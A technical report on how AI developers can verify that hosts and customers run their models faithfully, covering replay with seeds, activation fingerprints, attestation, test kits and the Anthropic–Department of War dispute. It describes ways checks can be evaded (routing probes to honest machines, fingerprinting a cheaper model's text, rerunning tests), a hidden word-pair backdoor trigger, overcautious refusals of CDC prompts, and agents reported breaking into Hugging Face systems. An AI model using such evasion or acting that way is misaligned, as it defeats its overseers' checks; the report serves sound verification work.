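This result covers one model on one task, so it doesn't show how quickly test results go out of date in general. In 2025, Facchini's software also didn't record which model version the service reported using. Facchini thinks OpenAI probably changed how it serves the model, but treats this as an interpretation.

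The companies don't promise much warning. In documents from six firms, Facchini found notice periods of zero to six months, and in both cases that could be checked, the firm gave less notice than it had promised. Facchini concludes that changes to the model should trigger new audits, regardless of the schedule, and that every answer should come with a record of the version that produced it.

Facchini focuses on customers, who can't see when a provider changes a model. A developer whose model runs on a partner's machines knows when it releases new weights, but the host decides when to upgrade its serving software, add a new type of chip or route traffic differently. If a contract had required new tests only after a change of model, the routine traffic change that made Anthropic's routing fault much worse would not have triggered any. Changes to software, chips, precision, prompt template,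 classifiers and routing should therefore trigger tests too.

The developer should also test again when a change has reached every server, because hosts often install updates gradually. Anthropic finished fixing the routing fault on Bedrock two weeks after it began rolling out the fix. A clean result halfway through might only have shown that the probes had reached servers that already had the fix.

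Tests triggered by a change have a weakness that Charnock and colleagues point out in a different setting. They compare four ways to time visits by outside evaluators who work on an AI developer's premises with access similar to an employee's.

| Timing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when the developer agrees | Easy to arrange | The developer may invite evaluators when it expects a good result |
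| Periodic, such as every three months | Results are comparable over time | The developer has time to prepare |
| After an event, such as a new model or an incident | Puts effort where the risk has changed | Evaluators rely on the developer to report the event |
| Unannounced, at the evaluators' choice | Shows normal conditions | Vetting, supervision and access are hard to arrange at short notice |

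One proposal is that evaluators should ideally be present continuously, because developers' systems change so quickly. Until that is feasible, they would visit periodically, with extra visits after important events.

Remote tests of a hosted model can be run from an ordinary account without vetting or supervision, so making them unannounced costs the developer almost nothing extra. Ten probes an hour come close to continuous testing. The developer can save larger comparisons, with hundreds of prompts for each behaviour, for when the host reports a change or a cumulative score starts to climb. Regular probes may also reveal changes that the host forgot to report or chose to hide.

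## Can a host prove what it ran?

Every test described so far uses the answers a host returns. A developer can also ask the host for evidence of how it produced them, such as the random numbers it used, some internal values from the model, or a statement signed by the chip. The host has to cooperate, which a developer can require in a contract with a cloud company but usually can't require of a company that has downloaded open weights.

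| What the host supplies | What it can show | Who can check it | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds, for replay | The promised model and settings produced the text | Anyone with the weights | Its own copy of the model |
| Compressed internal values | Somebody ran the promised model over the text | Anyone with the weights | Its own copy of the model |
| Sealed records, with proofs for a random sample | Large departures from the promised model are unlikely | An auditor without the weights | Whatever produces the proofs, so far a secure chip |
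| Zero-knowledge proofs | One exact computation took place | Anyone | The cryptography |
| Secret word patterns in summaries | The promised model wrote the summary | An auditor with the key | That the key is still secret |
| Attestation | A machine loaded particular software and weights | Anyone who knows what to expect | The chip's manufacturer |

### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

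A faithful host's answers vary because of random draws, but a formula generates those draws, so anyone who knows the formula and its starting number, called the seed, can reproduce them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check an answer token by token. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how vLLM and most other modern serving programs draw a token. For each candidate token $i$, the software takes the model's score $z_i$ (its logit), adds random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes the software pick each token as often as its probability requires.

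Suppose the booking assistant has written "The flight leaves at", the temperature is 1, and there are three candidates for the next token.

| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if the host reports this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ten | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| six | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The highest total belongs to "ten", so that is what the host should have written. If $\hat t$ is the token that should have won and $t^*$ is the one the host reported, the test measures the gap between their totals:

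$$\text{gap} = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If the host reports "noon", the gap is 0.1, which a small rounding difference could explain. If it reports "six", the gap is 1.5, which rounding would very rarely produce.

The seed leaves the host almost no freedom in choosing tokens. In the researchers' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Without the seed, "six" wouldn't look suspicious, because the model gives it a probability of about 10%, so a faithful host would sometimes write it.

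To check a whole answer, the developer sends a request with a seed and receives the host's text. It then runs the prompt and answer together through its own copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in one pass. It regenerates the noise from the seed, calculates the gap for each token, caps the extreme values and takes the average. The model scores each position based on the preceding tokens in the host's text, so one innocent mismatch doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. Scoring finished text is also typically three to five times as fast as generating it, because the chip can process many tokens at once.

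The developer sets the alarm threshold by running the same check on deployments it knows are faithful, using the chips and software it considers acceptable.

### How sensitive replay is

Karvonen and colleagues report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random batch of tokens from a faulty deployment looks worse than a random batch from a faithful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, replay detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens.

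That figure makes the results look slightly better than they are for a developer that can't tolerate many false alarms. The researchers also report a stricter AUC, which counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of faithful batches.

| Fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
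| 8-bit KV cache | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

At a few dollars per million tokens, even 10,000 tokens cost only a few cents. (The researchers drew the tokens at random from many answers. Three hundred consecutive tokens from one answer may be weaker evidence, since one unusual passage can affect many of them.)

The test missed the temperature change because this model's scores varied a good deal between types of chip, and the threshold had to allow for that. When the checker used the same chip type and serving software as the host, the test found all the faults within a few thousand tokens. One honest configuration, which ran the model on a different serving program, produced gaps as large as those from an 8-bit cache. The researchers left it out of the accepted set and say users should decide whether to accept such a difference.

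The average gap can also hide a rare bug. In one experiment, the sampler ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked one of the two most probable tokens at random. The average gap did not reveal this bug in the Qwen model, but a score based on only the very largest gaps reached an AUC of 1.0 with 10,000 tokens. Once a developer has calculated the gaps, it can score them in several ways with almost no extra computation.

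A developer without the sampling seeds can still score the host's text by how unlikely it is under the developer's own model, much as API-TAIL does. Karvonen and colleagues found that this simpler score needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect faults such as quantization. It is also easier to evade. When they adjusted the temperature of a quantized Llama model until its average score matched the original's, the simpler score did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the fault.

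At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone can use the method on an open-weight model without a seed. In November 2025 the researchers tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were about as close to the 16-bit reference as its advertised configuration implied, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

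A dishonest host could easily pass a check that uses only temperature-zero requests by running the promised model only for those requests. To check ordinary requests, the developer needs the host to accept seeds and to disclose how its software draws tokens, which usually takes a few dozen lines of code.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them, which often makes the service two to three times as fast. Hosts that use it would also have to supply a record of what happened to each token. The researchers sketch a way to replay such answers but haven't tested it.

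### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

When the host and the developer pick the same token, the gap is zero, so most tokens reveal nothing about small errors in the calculation. The model's internal values, called activations, are more informative. They form a list of several thousand numbers at each token, and small errors shift those numbers slightly even when the chosen token stays the same.

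Sending the whole list of activations for every token would use a lot of bandwidth. In Activation-DiFR, the second method in the same paper, the host and developer use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix. The host multiplies its activations by the matrix to get a much shorter list, perhaps eight numbers, and sends that as a fingerprint. The developer computes a fingerprint the same way from its own copy of the model and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so two lists that were far apart usually stay far apart after compression.

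Fingerprints detected 4-bit weights in the Qwen model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens (0.985 on the stricter measure). Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. Reaching an AUC of 0.999 for the cache took about 0.3 bytes of data per token when the host and checker used the same type of chip, and 7.25 bytes per token when the host used an older type.

Fingerprints show that somebody ran the promised model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A host could write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the promised one to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would defeat the purpose, because the host would bear the costs it was trying to avoid, but their own figures suggest that it would avoid some of them. If reading a text costs a third to a fifth as much as writing it, and the cheaper model costs a fifth as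 much as the promised one, the host pays 40% to 53% of what it would pay to write the answer with the promised model. It would still need enough memory for the promised model, but the saving could be tempting. Replay with a shared seed would expose the substitution, because the cheaper model would often pick different tokens from the promised one. The researchers recommend using the two methods together when the stakes are high.

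### Why replay suits a developer, and what privacy rules out

Both methods need the weights, so only the developer of a closed model, not its customers, can use them to check it. The developer also knows the intended template and settings, and if it supplies the serving software, it can copy the host's set-up closely enough to catch small faults.

A harder problem is that the developer can usually replay only its own probes. A replay needs the full prompt, the answer and the seed, which the developer usually doesn't have for customers' requests. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS doesn't let model developers see prompts or answers, and a bank may run a model in its own data centre specifically so that nobody else sees its documents. A host that recognises the developer's probes can therefore pass the check while treating customers' requests differently.

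One solution is to run the replay inside the host's systems. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a verification server on isolated hardware, which replays answers without slowing the machines that serve customers. They designed it to stop attackers from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers, but say it would also flag bugs. On Bedrock, such a server could replay a random sample of real requests and send the developer only the scores. AWS keeps traffic from Claude Fable for up to 30 days, so the server would have to replay it within that time.

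The developer would then have to trust whoever runs the verification server. If the host runs it, a dishonest host could report good scores for everything. An independent auditor could run it instead, or the server could be a machine whose hardware signs a statement of what software it is running.

### Proving a random sample of answers

*IMMACULATE* describes a way for an auditor to check a host without seeing the weights or customers' requests. The host publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to run. With every answer, it returns a commitment, a sealed record of the model's scores at each step that the host can't change later. The auditor poses as an ordinary user until an answer arrives, then identifies itself and asks for proof.

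To produce the proof, the host runs the request again at full precision, choosing the same token at every step. It then shows how far the original scores were from the full-precision ones. The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability across all tokens. If one version gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the other gives them 50% each, the distance is 0.1.

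Rounding errors from an honest host are rarely that large. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the host ran the model at the promised 16 bits, 1.7% when it used 8 bits, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed the limit.

Auditing a single answer usually won't reveal that a host has quantized the model. The test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit models, depending on the model and the type of question. It flagged at least 42% of answers from a substitute model. In the paper, the auditor therefore checks 3,000 requests a day and rejects the host if the test flags four or more.

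The paper assumes that a dishonest host mishandles at least 10% of requests, on the grounds that cheating on fewer wouldn't be worth the trouble. This assumption matters more for some faults than for others. For example, if the host answers 10% of requests with an 8-bit version of the model and the test flags 1% of those answers, it catches one request in 1,000.

| Share of requests the host serves at 8 bits | Expected flags per day | Chance of rejection on a given day |
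|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 35% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.03% |

At 10%, the auditor has about a 95% chance of rejecting the host within a week. At 1%, rejection would take around ten years on average. A host that replaced Llama 3 70B with the 8-billion version on 1% of requests would produce about 12 flags a day, so the auditor would almost certainly catch it on the first day. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests, so the assumption seems safer for deliberate cheating than for accidents.

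The verdict also depends on how often the test flags an honest answer. The paper estimates this rate at below 1 in 100,000. The experiments covered only a few thousand requests and flagged no honest answers, so the estimate comes from fitting a statistical curve to the extreme values. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an honest host would fail on about a third of days.

Recording the commitments reduced the host's throughput by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, so proofs are practical only for hosts with heavy traffic. Producing 3,000 proofs a day would add less than 1% to the machine time of a service with 300 million requests a day. For a host with 100,000 requests a day, the same number of proofs would take at least twelve times as much machine time as serving its customers.

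According to the paper's abstract, the method works without trusted hardware, but its prototype produces the proofs inside a secure area of an Intel processor. The auditor still has to trust Intel, although the host doesn't need special graphics chips to serve customers. The analysis covers only hosts that cheat to save or make money, not those that would pay more to run a different model, such as a version without the developer's safety training.

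Replay takes much less compute than sampled proof for a developer that holds the weights and can get seeds from the host. Sampled proof is more useful to someone who doesn't have the weights, such as a regulator or a large customer of a closed model. It can also reveal whether a host bills for more hidden reasoning tokens than the model produced, which comparing answers can't detect.

### Where zero-knowledge proofs stand

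A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The host would run the model and produce a mathematical proof that specific weights turned the prompt into the answer, without revealing the weights. Anyone could check the proof quickly without running the model.

In 2026 this is still far too slow for a commercial service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. At that speed, proving one 300-token answer would take about nine days. Proving 29 such answers, which would usually be enough to catch a host mishandling 10% of requests, would take about 266 days of computing. Rinberg and colleagues call the computation required prohibitive, and *IMMACULATE* reaches the same conclusion in 2026.

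The arithmetic is an obstacle as well as the speed. According to *IMMACULATE*, existing systems need calculations that come out identically every time, so they restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which graphics chips handle inefficiently. A host would then have to serve a whole-number version of the model. That version is itself quantized, so a proof that the host ran it correctly wouldn't show that it behaves like the version the developer tested.

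### Secret marks in reasoning summaries

Some services show users a short summary of the model's reasoning along with the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, hide evidence of the model's identity in that summary and leave the answer unmarked. For each model, an auditor secretly selects about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in summaries. The auditor later counts those words in a summary.

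In tests on four models with up to 7 billion weights, this method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Shuffling sentences or deleting words barely affected detection, but translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the average to 79%. A host could also train its substitute model to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case 63% of these forgeries passed.

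The marks verify only the summary, so a host could pass the test by using the promised model to write the summaries and a cheaper one to write the answers.

### Statements signed by the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner can't read or alter from outside. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips can run language models inside one. A developer could use it to check a host as follows:

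1. As the protected machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads, and of the weights. Together these hashes are called the measurement.
2. The developer sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature with the manufacturer, confirms that the statement contains its random number (so that the host can't reuse an old statement), and compares the measurement with a list it has approved.

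The protection slows a model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell by about 3%, from 971 tokens a second to 943. With a single request it fell by 15%, and the wait for the first token rose by 9% to 16%. Another study, cited in *IMMACULATE*, reports an overhead of around 20% on the H100. A busy host would probably care most about throughput with many requests at once, where Cai and colleagues found the smallest loss. But they tested a small model on a single chip, and the largest models need many chips working together.

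Attestation is also compatible with promises of privacy, because a signed measurement covers every request the machine handles without disclosing any of them. Replay requires someone to read the requests. With suitable settings, the protected area can also hide customers' prompts from the host.

In exchange, the developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who obtained a signing key could sign false statements about any machine. The chip also sits in the host's building, so its protection has to withstand someone with physical access and plenty of time. This matters less when the host is a large cloud company that mainly wants to avoid mistakes than when it is an unknown reseller.

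A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it works. In 2025, Anthropic's sampling code dropped the most probable token. A protected machine running that code would still have produced a valid attestation, and if the developer had approved the code, the attestation would also have passed the developer's check. Attestation can show that the host runs the software the developer tested, but the developer still has to test it well.

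Attestation also makes routine changes harder. Each new version of the serving software or chip driver changes the measurement, so the developer has to approve it in advance or treat the host's next update as a fault. To approve it, the developer has to know what the software does, so Cai and colleagues say that the serving software should be open source and that somebody has to publish or verify the expected hashes. A developer that supplies its own serving software to the cloud can calculate the hashes itself.

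Finally, many hosts don't have the right chips. *IMMACULATE* notes that only certain Nvidia chips support this kind of protection for language models, and that hosts using Google's or Amazon's AI chips would need an expensive redesign. In 2025, Cai and colleagues considered the main barriers to be the need for particular hardware and the need for hosts willing to offer attestation.

### Signed weights and quantized copies

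Measuring the weights helps only if the developer knows what hash to expect. Developers increasingly sign the files they release, so anyone can confirm that a downloaded file is the original. But many people run a quantized copy that somebody else made, and the original signature doesn't cover it.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examines how often an outsider could link a quantized copy of a model to its original by repeating the conversion and getting an identical file. In August 2026, the researchers listed the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and could assess 198 of them. For 148 of those, the original weights and any other data needed for the conversion were available, at least in principle. None of the 198 recorded the software environment the publisher had used, so none gave enough information for a reliable check.

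The missing details can be very small. In a trial with eight files from four collections, researchers could reproduce only one from the published description alone. After supplying two more settings, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

One setting was the precision used for each part of the model. A file labelled "4-bit" may keep some parts at higher precision, and you can't tell which from the label. The other setting controls how the processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates $1.05 \times 1.05 + 0.003$. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.10, and adding 0.003 still gives 1.10 after rounding. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.11. The default varies between processors, so two honest people can follow the same instructions and produce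 different files.

When the researchers switched off the combined calculation, both types of processor produced identical files in all four formats they tested. Switching it off made no measurable difference to the quality of the one model they checked, so publishers could easily do the same.

Some conversions also use calibration data, which records how important each weight is. The researchers tried to recreate one publisher's calibration data from the same source text and got slightly different numbers. Using those numbers in the conversion changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. An outsider therefore needs the original calibration file as well as a description of how the publisher made it.

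The publisher's signature on the quantized copy would prove only who made it, since someone who had hidden a harmful change in the copy could also sign it validly. A statistical comparison with an honestly made copy isn't a safe substitute for an exact match. In the study, such a comparison could detect randomly scattered changes once there were enough of them, but it missed a targeted edit to one part of the model.

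A developer can avoid most of this by making the quantized copies itself and publishing a hash for each one it authorises. The host then loads the official file, and its measurement can be checked against the published hash. If a host wants to make its own copy, the developer can ask for a signed list of everything that went into it and repeat the conversion to check the result. The host could also run the conversion in a trusted execution environment, which can sign a record of the program used, the original weights and the resulting file.

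### What a proof of computation leaves out

Correct evidence about which model a host ran doesn't show that the host's safeguards worked. Suppose a host's biology classifier has failed, and the model answers a customer's question that the classifier should have blocked. The developer replays the request, and every token matches. The fingerprints also match, and an attestation that covers only the model and its serving software is valid.

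Replay covers more of the system when the developer assembles the full prompt itself. If the host has added instructions or used the wrong template, the replayed scores will differ, as they did for Cerebras and DeepInfra. If the developer accepts the host's record of the model's input, the scores will match no matter what the host added. In both cases, replay does not check anything that runs after the model has written its answer, including the output classifier and the tool-call parser.

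A host can extend attestation to the classifiers and the parser by loading them inside the protected area. The measurement has to include their settings too, because a classifier with a threshold so high that it never blocks anything has the same weights as a working one. Some settings, such as a list of exempt customers, may change every day. The developer could sign each new version of such lists and have the protected software reject any version without the developer's signature. Tests of the safeguards themselves, such as comparing block rates, would still be needed to show that the approved settings work.

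An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. A host could run ten protected machines and a thousand ordinary ones, send suspected tests to the ten, and supply a genuine attestation whenever asked. Cai and colleagues describe this kind of routing as a way to evade tests that use known prompts, and it would work just as well against attestation.

The chip can create an encryption key inside the protected area and include the public half in its signed statement. A customer's software would check the statement and encrypt each request with that key, so that only the protected machine could read it. Every customer's software would have to do this, and any server that decrypts requests on the way to the model would need the same protection.

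A developer can check whether a host ran every request on protected machines by comparing totals. Suppose the protected machines keep a signed count of the requests they handle, and it shows 2 million in a month when the host billed its customers for 3 million. The other million went to machines for which the developer has no evidence. The billing figure comes from the host, so an auditor would have to confirm it.

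## What can be checked when the developer is shut out of the deployment?

All the checks described so far need some connection between the developer and the host, which some installations don't allow. A bank may run a model in its own data centre with no internet connection, and a defence ministry may run one on a classified network that the developer's staff aren't allowed to access.

Outsiders rarely learn how such installations work, but in 2026 a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) put many details on the public record. OpenAI also published an account of its own arrangement with the department, which is quite different from Anthropic's.

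### What Anthropic could see and change

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has also had access, through Anthropic's partners, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands a model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts.

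Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce those limits only through the contract, because it had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't directly see what the department did with the model.

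Anthropic also can't patch a delivered model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only if the department approves it. Before each approval, the department and the cloud companies test the new model's security and behaviour. They send prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.

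The customer checks its supplier, Anthropic, but the court's account describes no way for Anthropic to find out whether an installation uses the right template or has the monitor switched on.

Anthropic probably won't learn of a problem until someone complains. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this once it found out. If the CDC had first tested a few hundred harmless prompts typical of its work, it could have found the refusals before its staff ran into them.

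Most of these facts come from declarations by Anthropic's executives. The department didn't dispute them, but nobody inspected the machines for the court. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had likewise told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models.

### Why the department wanted its supplier to have less control

The department asked Anthropic to drop both prohibitions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March 2026 the department designated it a supply chain risk, which barred it from national security systems.

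Part of the department's case was about who makes decisions. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. But even an occasional call could be a serious problem for a unit with two minutes to act, however good the supplier's reasons for the rule.

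The rest of the case was about whether the department could trust the model. Michael first wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The department later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by training a hidden fault into it.

That worry has a stronger technical basis. A supplier could train a model to misbehave only when it reads one particular pair of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. A test of 100,000 prompts with 500 words each contains at most about 50 million different pairs of neighbouring words, or 2% of the total, so it would probably miss the trigger. But this is true of every supplier's models, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The department also offered no evidence that its existing tests were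 inadequate or that Anthropic planned any sabotage.

Two courts reached opposite results under different statutes. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the department had retaliated against the company for public criticism and that the statute covers sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about contract terms. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could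 in theory supply updates. The court also cited past refusals, even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought a rehearing was likely.

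The Washington ruling matters for verification because training is probably the safeguard that best survives delivery to an isolated network. A trained refusal is part of the weights, and the customer can test for it before accepting the model, whereas a classifier works only if the customer keeps it running. If US procurement law treats such refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier, developers may leave them out of government models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a broader warning, made in October by seventeen former officials, that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all.

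The department still has a legitimate interest in knowing what a model will refuse, since an unexpected refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. A developer could give the customer a full list of intended refusals, with test prompts for each. The customer would then know which refusals to expect, and both sides could later use the list to check whether anything had changed.

### What OpenAI says it can verify

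OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day the department's deadline for Anthropic ran out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates itself. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. It doesn't supply models for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one on board a drone.

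| After delivery, can the developer... | Anthropic, with Claude Gov | OpenAI, with its classified cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| See prompts? | No | Not stated |
| Run safeguards? | No; the monitor's scores stay with the customer | Yes, including classifiers |
| Change the deployment? | Only by offering a new model for approval | It can update the classifiers; nothing stated about the model |
| Shut the model down? | No | It can end the contract; no technical means stated |
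| Have staff involved? | It answers feedback and requests | Yes, engineers and safety researchers with security clearance |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department let OpenAI have a kind of continuing control that Anthropic never had. That fits poorly with the department's original complaint about Anthropic, and better with the view that the department objected mainly to the usage restrictions and to Anthropic's public stance.

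"Verify" may also be too strong a word for what OpenAI can do. A classifier can process a request but often has no access to the facts that make it lawful or unlawful. Suppose an analyst asks the model to find the phone numbers that appear on both of two lists. Whether this is illegal surveillance depends on who owns the phones and how the department obtained the lists, and the request may contain neither fact. OpenAI publishes no test results for its classifiers and doesn't say whether their alerts can leave the classified network.

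Each company has criticised the other's approach. OpenAI says that other developers' national security deployments relied mainly on usage policies, and the court's description of Claude Gov partly supports this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was not a neutral judge, since he wrote the memo within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

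### Acceptance tests and sealed test kits

A developer that can't access an installation can still ask for tests before the customer takes it over. The developer would supply the prompts, its reference deployment's answers, and a hash of the weights. The customer would run the prompts on the finished installation, with the final template, parser and classifiers, before loading any secret data. The developer's engineers may be able to attend, since the machine would hold nothing secret yet.

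This would catch faults like those in vLLM's first version of Kimi K2. The developer could rig the test by choosing prompts it knows the model handles well, so the customer should add its own, as the Department of War does. The customer could change the system prompt after passing the test, and even an honest customer's next software update could make the result out of date.

To repeat the test later, the developer could leave a sealed kit on the isolated network, with several encrypted sets of prompts and a program to run and grade them. When a test is due, the developer would give the customer the key to one set. The key is short enough to read out over the phone. The customer would run the prompts and return the results within an hour or so. It couldn't prepare in advance because it wouldn't have seen the prompts before receiving the key.

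The customer's security staff will want to inspect everything that leaves the network, because a program from outside could hide secrets in its output. The results should therefore be short and readable, for example a count of blocked requests in each category. If the customer also agrees to release the model's full answers, the developer can replay them on its own copy of the model. The prompts came from the developer, so the answers shouldn't contain the customer's documents, though they could reveal something about a secret system prompt.

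The customer controls the machine and could falsify the results by running the kit on a clean copy of the model, editing the totals, or repeating the test until the deployment passes. The equivalence test with 765 prompts, described earlier, has about a 5% chance of passing a deployment that blocks 97% of harmful requests instead of 99%. Running it ten times with new random draws and reporting the best result would raise that chance to 40%. A short deadline limits the number of attempts, and attestation could show which software produced the result if the customer releases the signed statement.

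A bank that bought a model to review contracts has little reason to cheat on such a test, but customers have more reason to cheat when the test covers limits they dislike. For example, a defence ministry would probably run a tool-call test honestly, but a developer should give less weight to the ministry's own report that its surveillance safeguards are still on.

### People on site

Staff with security clearance can inspect what a test kit can't reveal, such as the configuration files, the list of exempt users and the alerts that nobody followed up. OpenAI says it will have engineers helping the government, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It doesn't say what they may inspect or what they can report to colleagues who lack clearance.

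The second point may matter more. If an engineer finds a disabled classifier on a classified system, secrecy rules may prevent her from telling the people at OpenAI who decide whether to continue the contract about it. The two sides could agree in advance on a few unclassified messages, such as "the safeguards match the approved list" or "they don't, and the customer has declined to fix them".

The customer could mislead these visitors by showing them one installation and running another. The engineers could also slant their reports, because their job is to help this customer and their employer wants to keep the contract. It would be safer to have the safety researchers do the checking and report to someone with no sales targets.

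In principle, an independent tester would have neither conflict. Charnock and colleagues describe two recent visits by outside evaluators to AI developers. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that distributes AI models. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

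In both visits, evaluators examined a developer's own systems at the developer's invitation. In a classified installation, the tester would need permission from the customer as well as the developer, and security clearance for everyone involved. The experience at OpenAI suggests that a tester should arrange its access before anything goes wrong.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get any information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. Developers could redact sensitive details from the published report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. The same terms could work for a bank or a ministry, and readers who can't see the evidence would at least know whether something important was missing.

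The tester could still falsify the result, perhaps to please whoever pays for the next visit, and whoever controls access could steer the tester away from a problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board and eventually to a government body. When the customer is a government department, that body would have to be a separate one, such as an inspector general or a parliamentary committee.

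### Logs that the developer can read later

Claude Gov's risk scores are already a kind of log, although Anthropic can't see them. A customer could release monthly totals, or the full records once they are no longer secret. Anthropic would then want to check that nobody had altered the data before its release.

A hash chain provides this. If $r_k$ is the $k$-th record and $H$ is a hash function, the machine calculates

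$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, r_k)$$

Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering a single record changes every later hash. Once a day the customer sends the developer the latest hash, which reveals nothing useful about the records provided each one includes a secret random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents. When the customer releases the log, the developer recalculates the chain. If somebody changed Tuesday's records on Friday, the result won't match the hash sent on Tuesday evening.

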